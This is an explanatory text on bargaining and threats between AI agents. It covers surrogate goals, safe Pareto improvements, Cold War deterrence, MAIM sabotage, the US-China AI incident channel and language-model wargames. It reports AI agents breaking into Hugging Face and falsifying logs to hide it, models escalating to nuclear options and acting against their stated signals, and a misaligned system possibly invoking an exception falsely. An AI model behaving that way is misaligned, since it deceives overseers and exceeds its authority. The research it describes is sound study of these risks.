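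That figure is probably too high for the typical attack, because the firms that hire a negotiator tend to be larger and in more trouble than the rest. The fall in payments isn't clean evidence about refusal policies either, because many victims stopped paying after they got better backups or learned that gangs don't reliably delete stolen data, and police broke up two of the largest gangs around the same time. A victim with a good backup loses less by refusing, so the harm in the calculation is lower and the refusal doesn't test the policy itself.

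## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A target that refuses to give in still suffers whenever the threatener carries out the threat. Another approach leaves the target as likely to give in as before but changes what the threatener destroys.

In the example from the section on threats, a competitor says it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking a principal's business unless the principal leaves the local market. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the principal has told its AI agent to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing it from spending $100 on those advertisements. Preventing the burning is the agent's surrogate goal. The competitor can now threaten to burn its own money, and the agent is as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out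 the threat, the competitor loses $100 and the business loses nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost the principal $300 and be worth $200 to the competitor, that the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage, and that the agent gives in 60% of the time.

| Competitor threatens to | Competitor's average | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = +$80 | −0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −$580 |
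| Burn $100 | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = +$80 | −0.6 × 300 = −$180 |

The competitor does equally well either way, so it has no reason to resist the change, as it would if the agent adopted a policy of refusing. The principal also doesn't need to know how likely the competitor was to make a threat, which it would need to know to buy the competitor off in advance. But the principal still loses $300 whenever its agent gives in, because a surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that fail.

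### Why the threatener must believe it

The competitor will switch only if it trusts the agent to treat the two threats alike. It has reason to doubt this, since burning money does the agent's principal no harm. Suppose the competitor thinks the agent would give in to the burning threat only 55% of the time. That threat is then worth 0.55 × 200 − 0.45 × 100 = $65, less than the $80 it expects from threatening to run the advertisements, so it goes back to the harmful threat.

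The principal can make up for this doubt with a discount. If its agent treats the burning of $67 as equal to $100 of hostile advertising, the burning threat is worth $80 again even at 55%. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the relation between the two costs a cost ratio in its April 2026 research agenda. A small discount is useful even when the competitor has no doubts, because without one the competitor is indifferent between the two threats and might run the advertisements.

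The drawback of a larger discount is that more competitors will make threats. At a price of $100, a threat is worth making if the target is more than 33% likely to give in, but at $67 the threshold is only 25%. Alternatively, the principal could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the business itself. But a competitor that had never heard of surrogate goals, or didn't understand them, would then be refused more often and run its advertisements more often.

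### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

The idea goes back to work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and to Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which also described some of the difficulties. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) made it part of a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They consider players who each delegate a game to a representative whose skill they trust. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could instead agree on instructions that restrict the representatives' options and change how they score outcomes, so that every player is sure to do at least as well as under the default.

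A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a Pareto improvement safe if the players don't need to guess how their representatives would have played to know that it is one. The players therefore don't have to agree on how likely each outcome is, or on what is fair, to accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

The earlier game of Chicken can illustrate this. Countries A and B each send an AI representative, which either holds firm, demanding 60% of the prize, or gives way. Each representative also chooses between live and dummy weapons. A side with dummy weapons loses everything to a side with live ones, so by default both choose live weapons. If both representatives use dummy weapons and hold firm, they fight a mock battle that does little damage and leaves each side with a payoff of 0.4.

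The countries now agree to allow only dummy weapons, and each tells its representative to score the mock battle as 0.1, the same as a real war. A's number comes first in each cell.

| What the representatives do | Countries get by default | Representatives' scores under the new instructions | Countries get under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
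| Only A holds firm | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Only B holds firm | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Both hold firm | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The representatives face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices, whatever those would have been, assuming they play games with identical scores in the same way. Both countries do better than before if the representatives clash and the same if they don't. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's talk announcement *Fellows' Spotlight*, the researcher Nathaniel Sauerberg similarly describes SPIs as commitments that keep a game strategically equivalent to the original but improve its payoffs.

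The change is safe only if the representatives use the false score. If they scored the mock battle at its true value of 0.4, holding firm would always bring them at least as much as giving way, and more whenever the other side gave way. Both would therefore always hold firm, and each country would get 0.4. If the representatives would otherwise have split the prize evenly, each country would be 0.1 worse off.

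Single combat between champions in war had a similar purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists it as a precedent, along with "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy, but warns that such comparisons have important limits. A losing army could always ignore the result of single combat and fight, whereas the theory assumes that the players can bind themselves.

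The guarantee also compares the new instructions only with the default ones. Oesterheld has pointed out that this leaves a gap in the justification. Country A might do even better by telling its representative to hold firm with live weapons no matter what, and the table doesn't show that it should prefer the mock battle to that.

### Programs that renegotiate

One way to close this gap is to find a change that helps the parties whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that act through programs able to read one another's code. Each agent can turn its original program into a renegotiation program. If the other side's program is of a different kind, the renegotiation program does exactly what the original would have done. If both sides use renegotiation programs, each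 program still makes its original demand, but if the demands clash, each proposes outcomes that both sides would prefer to the conflict. If the proposals match, the agents take that outcome, and otherwise the conflict goes ahead.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so under their original programs the device goes off. Under renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then attempts a takeover without doomsday devices. One of them will lose this conflict, but both prefer it to the device going off. They could also fall back to simulating a war and honouring the result.

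DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent will be at least as willing to use programs of this kind as its original one, and that when all agents use them, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this minimum as each player's least preferred trade. In the game of Chicken, the efficient outcomes are the even split and the two 60–40 splits, so the minimum is 0.4 for each side, compared with 0.1 from war.

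The floor is this low so that A doesn't reward B for refusing. If A offered B a fallback worth 0.5, B would get more by clashing with a firm A than by giving way to it. With a fallback worth 0.4, B gets the same either way. Yudkowsky's 2013 rule on unfair offers, described earlier, relies on similar reasoning.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agents commit without seeing each other's choices, although the group's unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption. It also assumes that each agent can verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that never arose, and that no agent expects those who decline an SPI to bargain harder against those who accept one. The group also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally,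 which a counterpart could exploit by renegotiating more aggressively.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Language models have no table of scores that a developer can edit, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could make models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat. Their example of a pointless threat is to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

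The models needed some preparation. Several never gave in to anything, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote instructions that made the models' responses to ordinary threats more varied and told them to ignore pointless ones. They then sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

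- A prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on surrogate threats paired with answers to the matching ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure, in which the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates any such threat into the ordinary one, and finally answers the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
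- The same procedure with a model specially trained to translate.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. A model that took the surrogate goal too literally might, for example, waste its principal's resources campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house with money inside.

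| Method | Match between answers to surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in behaviour in the non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also barely changed the models' answers to ordinary threats, while the prompt changed them noticeably. Neither method made models more likely to give in to pointless threats, but the prompt's effect on this varied by model. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. It did not affect GPT-4's scores,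 but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about its character and views.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step procedure because it has smaller side effects. In the last step the model sees only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps go right, it answers as it normally would. By contrast, a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat might reason that refusing will hurt nobody.

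The procedure worked less well on GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. For fine-tuning, Oesterheld and colleagues trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. Training a model on its own answers to ordinary threats worked better than training it on GPT-4's answers.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers fine-tuned the models in April 2024, using a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023. The other models named above are also several generations old. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more faithfully, which would narrow the gap between the methods. The advantage of separate conversations is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

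The experiments tested only the target's side, so they do not show that a threatener would trust such an agent and switch to burning money. Real targets can also do more than give in or refuse. A business could answer hostile advertisements with its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. If the original threat would also have harmed a third party, the surrogate threat might not, which could change who intervenes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

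### Why a party might decline

Everyone gains if everyone uses an SPI and bargains as before, but a party may bargain differently once the SPI is in place. In the game with dummy weapons, each representative scores a clash as 0.1, but its country knows the true value is 0.4. If A can choose its representative after the agreement, it does best to send one that always holds firm. B can predict this and will either send a firm one too or refuse the agreement. Insurers face the same problem when customers take less care because they are covered.

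B might therefore accept an SPI only if A's demands don't depend on whether B accepts. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, A demands what it would have if B had declined. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands what it would have if it had known beforehand that B would decline. Suppose A expects B to join and demands 60% whatever B does. If A had known that B would decline, it would have demanded only 50%. This satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If B then declines, A's higher demand makes a real war more likely than if nobody had thought of SPIs. Researchers don't yet agree whether the stricter condition is necessary.

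The answer affects when to adopt a surrogate goal. An agent that already wants to prevent money from being burned has a reason to keep its demands modest. If someone with nothing at stake sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, the demands may be too high. Oesterheld therefore argues that an agent should adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists signalling aggressiveness as a second obstacle. A country may look readier for real war if it declines the mock battle, and afraid of war if it accepts. But accepting could also look aggressive, because a country that plans to make high demands gains most from making conflict less destructive. Suppose that B always holds firm, and that A gives way half the time. With the SPI, B gets 0.5 on average. Without it, B gets more than that only if its refusal makes A give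 way more than 80% of the time. Refusing therefore has to be a very effective signal of toughness to be worthwhile, at least when war is this destructive.

The parties might also want different SPIs, which recreates the original bargaining problem. Suppose one kind of mock battle leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.4, another does the reverse, and the real war follows if each insists on its favourite. If both are willing to yield, they toss a coin and each averages 0.45. Compared with yielding, insisting gains A only 0.05 if B yields and loses it 0.3 if B also insists, so A should insist only if it thinks B is more than 86% likely to yield. In the original game, the threshold for holding firm was 75%. This disagreement is easier to settle because any SPI is much better than war, but it could still lead to war. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of acceptable fallbacks, none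 of which gives the other side more than it would get by conceding, so that the sets are more likely to overlap.

### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default unless something prevents them, and its 2026 agenda covers possible obstacles. Early systems, or the people overseeing them, could make crude commitments that rule out an SPI later or discourage others from agreeing to one. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, for some of the reasons given in the earlier discussion of systems that rewrite their own goals. But if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, the surviving system could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted. The exception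 would need careful wording, since a misaligned system might claim that it applied.

One of the agenda's three parts is to test current models for what the group calls SPI-incompatible behaviour and reasoning. A model might recommend an irrevocable commitment without considering the alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, misunderstand what an SPI is, or be overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later to more elaborate simulations.

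DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for these tests, next steps that build on his first attempts, and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous mistake. The published evidence is still thin, since the agenda gives only one preliminary example and no failure rates. Its remark that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, is anecdotal. The group expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and doesn't know how well the results will carry over to future systems. It also worries that training against these failures could backfire, for instance by making models delay commitments that would have helped.

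One of the other two parts is theoretical work on when agents would choose SPIs, which the group would condense into a case for AI companies to keep the option open. The other is preparation for handing more of the research to AI assistants. The group is building a benchmark of SPI research tasks to find out which ones it can trust models with. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because a benchmark that helped improve models' general abstract reasoning could also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The group is less concerned about sabotage than researchers in other areas of AI safety, because it sees no clear reason for even a misaligned assistant to undermine a change that leaves every party better off.

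The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research for 2026 also includes DiGiovanni's plans for 2027, which the group may revise after hearing from experts. Another post on the list argues that researchers should stop assuming that bargaining agents play an equilibrium, and should instead ask what each agent could reasonably believe about the others and what it would expect from each choice given those beliefs. This would move the theory towards the assumptions about beliefs that the 2024 guarantee already depends on. Testing those assumptions would require agents that can read each other's commitments and have something to lose. Nobody has yet run such a test with language models on both sides of a threat.

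## What nuclear deterrence and Cold War crises teach

The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for four decades, but neither used them against the other. Strategists still disagree about how much of this was due to deterrence and how much to luck, so it is unclear whether rivals armed with advanced AI should rely on similar threats.

### When mutual deterrence is stable

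Nuclear deterrence is stable if neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. This requires each side to have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued that owning bombs did not guarantee this ability, because a surprise attack might destroy the bombers on their airfields.

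Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at 80% of the time. An attacker that fires everything destroys 800 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 200. Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads. The attacker can fire 200 missiles, aim two warheads at each of the victim's 1,000, and expect only 40 to survive, while keeping 800 of its own. Forty missiles could still ruin a country, so attacking would be foolish if peace were likely to last. But a leader who was sure war was coming would much rather strike first. Submarines reduce this temptation because an attacker can't find them all.

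The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the victim to find out who was responsible. Radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, but a bomb hidden in a ship would be harder to trace. Each side must also know which acts would bring retaliation. Schelling pointed out that a rival can wear away a vague threshold by taking small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

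Leaders also need time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten minutes. A leader whose forces would survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but a leader who might lose them has to decide whether to launch before any missiles could land.

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that when a stable nuclear balance makes two sides confident of avoiding nuclear war, they might feel freer to fight in smaller ways. This effect is now known as the stability-instability paradox.

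### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal the next day. The only American concession made public was a promise not to invade Cuba.

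Secrecy made the concession easier for Kennedy, because openly trading away an ally's missiles under pressure would have hurt him politically. It also misled later policymakers, who could conclude that firmness alone had worked. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. AI negotiators that made all their agreements public could not make private concessions.

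The same day, both leaders lost control of some of their forces. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who was on board, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

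To deter attacks on American planes, Kennedy's advisers had decided beforehand that the United States would bomb any battery that shot one down. When a battery did so, Kennedy held back. A software agent bound to the earlier policy would have bombed the battery, even though Khrushchev had not ordered the shootdown. The models in earlier sections treat each state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out this kind of error.

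### Two alarms in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His reasons were that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

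Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for confirmation from radar. Popular accounts often say that he alone prevented a nuclear war, which probably overstates his role. But his report spared his superiors from having to decide whether to wait, during a tense month. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

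The tension mattered because how credible an alarm is depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm is real about 1% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm is real about half the time. An automated system that responded the same way in both situations would be wrong in one of them.

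Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the alert level in response.

Historians disagree about how close Able Archer 83 came to causing a war. In a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who published many of the documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also thinks the danger was serious. But an American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. Vojtech Mastny argues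 that Moscow's spies inside NATO were well placed to know that no attack was coming. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used Eastern European archives to argue that the KGB's programme for detecting a surprise attack was still rudimentary and that the Warsaw Pact knew Able Archer was an exercise.

The evidence that Soviet leaders nearly ordered an attack is weak, because an alert can be a precaution and historians still lack most of the records of what the leadership believed. But American officials clearly did not know how their exercise looked from Moscow, and years later American agencies reached opposite conclusions about how Moscow had seen it. Two governments with good spies can therefore misread each other without either finding out.

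### Hotlines and inspections

In 1962 it took the Americans nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June. It carried text, partly because leaders feared misunderstanding each other in conversation. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading there were going to investigate, not to join the war.

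The United States fitted nuclear weapons with code locks so that local commanders could not use the weapons on their own. A 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and a 1988 agreement required each side to announce missile launches. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 missiles, including American ones in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could strike with only minutes of warning. Each side sent inspectors to check that the other complied.

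The evidence that these measures helped comes from individual episodes like the *Liberty*, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without them. Treaties also tended to follow improvements in relations, so they may have been as much a result of trust as a cause of it. Communication channels work only if the other side answers and passes messages on. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, and their alarm went up to President Yeltsin. China declined an American request for a call between defence chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

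### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might start by spying and hacking, for instance to spoil a training run, and go on to attack power plants or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to attack. To keep deterrence stable, they proposed that states make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of their projects.

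Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens punishment, whereas MAIM mostly threatens to make the project fail, and this changes how reliable the threat has to be. If a nuclear attacker would gain 20 from attacking and lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 2% chance of retaliation cancels the gain. Now suppose an AI project costs a state 10 and would bring it a prize worth 100. How often rivals must succeed in sabotaging the project to deter the state depends on what the sabotage does.

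| Effect of successful sabotage | Project is not worth trying if sabotage succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| It ends the project for good | 90% of the time |
| It ends the project and does a further 100 of damage | 45% of the time |
| It delays the project, leaving half the value of the prize | Never: the project is still worth 40 after certain sabotage |

The last row describes a serious problem because software is easy to copy. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but a developer can keep the model's weights elsewhere and continue once it finds new chips. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), partly because sabotage is much less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford made a similar case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably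 Won't Work* (2025). A defender of the proposal could answer that a delay is enough if it gives governments time to negotiate, or if being a year late means losing the race. Copying can also reduce the need for sabotage, since a rival that steals the weights has less reason to fear the leader.

A state's AI capability is harder to measure than its missile stockpile because it depends partly on ideas that satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American observers in January 2025, even though they had followed Chinese chip supplies closely. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened. The threshold Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasise most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research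 on their own and improve very quickly. But companies automate research gradually, so it may be unclear when a project crosses that threshold. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines need to be clearer and come earlier, while rivals still have time to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information or perfectly sharp red lines, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. They also judged MAIM against the alternatives. A government that rejects it still has to explain why a frightened rival would leave its data centres alone. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states can simply choose not to be in this position, but a weaker one to the charge of instability, because poor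 information could increase the pressure for preventive attack described earlier.

If recursive self-improvement took weeks, a rival would have only that long to detect it, agree on a response and carry out the sabotage. Governments might prepare by hiding malicious software in each other's data centres, or by letting automated systems decide when to use it. Either would leave less time for somebody like Petrov to doubt an alarm.

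Cyberattacks are hard to trace, which weakens deterrence. Suppose a state would gain 20 from sabotaging a rival's project and lose 100 if the rival retaliated, and the rival would retaliate 60% of the time if it identified the culprit. If the rival identifies the culprit 90% of the time, the state's expected loss is 54, so it holds back. At 30%, the expected loss is 18, so it goes ahead. Victims may also mistake an ordinary bug for an attack, or blame the wrong country.

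Since 2026, governments facing an attack have also had to consider that nobody ordered it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. When Soviet officers shot down a U-2 in 1962 without Moscow's approval, Khrushchev could at least tighten the chain of command they belonged to.

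It is also unclear what a second strike would be under MAIM. A state whose main AI project has failed could respond with hacking, bombs or a hidden copy of its model, but none of these is an established deterrent like a missile submarine. Nuclear stability requires each side's weapons to be safe from attack while its cities remain exposed, whereas MAIM requires the AI projects themselves to stay vulnerable. Better security at data centres would keep criminals from stealing a model, but it would also make sabotage less likely to work, and a rival might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

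### The US–China channel

Governments would benefit from a way to explain accidents to each other whether or not they accept MAIM. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the two governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks by November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

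An agreement to open a channel leaves harder questions unresolved. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. An incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. Without such rules, a government might learn about a runaway agent from the agent's victim. The Norwegian rocket incident shows that warnings must also reach the people monitoring for attacks.

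The channel still seemed to be a plan in mid-November. Before travelling to Shenzhen, where the two presidents met on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed a direct line for serious incidents among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would be on the 27th.

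After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which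 decisions must stay with people. An officer could then satisfy the rule by approving in seconds whatever the system proposed, without the grounds for doubt that Petrov had.

The dialogue also depends on trade relations, since it takes place within the trade talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported that in early December China's commerce ministry included among its complaints those limits and the sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could also suspend the AI dialogue.

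## How language models behave in simulated crises

Armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and advice to decision-makers. Language models could therefore influence a crisis even if people make the final decisions. To find out how, researchers have given models the role of national leaders in invented crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had five models act for rival nations in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the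 scenario affected their choices a good deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 later models with results similar to Rivera's.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games, in which the players could build up reputations. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

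On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and declared what it intended to do. This declaration, or signal, did not have to match its action.

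The side that chose the higher option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Once a side chose a nuclear-level option, an accident had a 5–15% chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. Only that side knew the change was an accident.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use | Actions that matched its signal |
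|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

The wins leave out the games in which a model played itself.

In every game at least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons, and in 20 of the 21 at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using them on the battlefield. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one of these wars was deliberate. In that game, Gemini launched on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to its text, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would be annihilated.

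Newspapers turned the 20 games out of 21 into the misleading claim that AI used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne's count covers every option scored 450 or above, but two of those options, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, not attacks. It also includes moves that an accident had escalated. Counting by game also makes a rare choice look common. A model with a 5% chance of reaching 450 on each turn would do so at least once in 64% of 20-turn games. According to a critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, no model chose an option scored 450 or above in more than 11% of its actions.

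### Why nobody conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model picked one. The mildest option the models chose was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

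The game's rules may be a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. A concession gave up territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. There was therefore no bargaining range, meaning no settlement that would leave both sides better off, unless a model cared about the imaginary casualties. Several of the scenario texts also warned that backing down would lose the leader allies or prestige. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about whether the models would overlook a deal that was better for both sides, which is what the theory of costly conflict is about.

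### Deadlines

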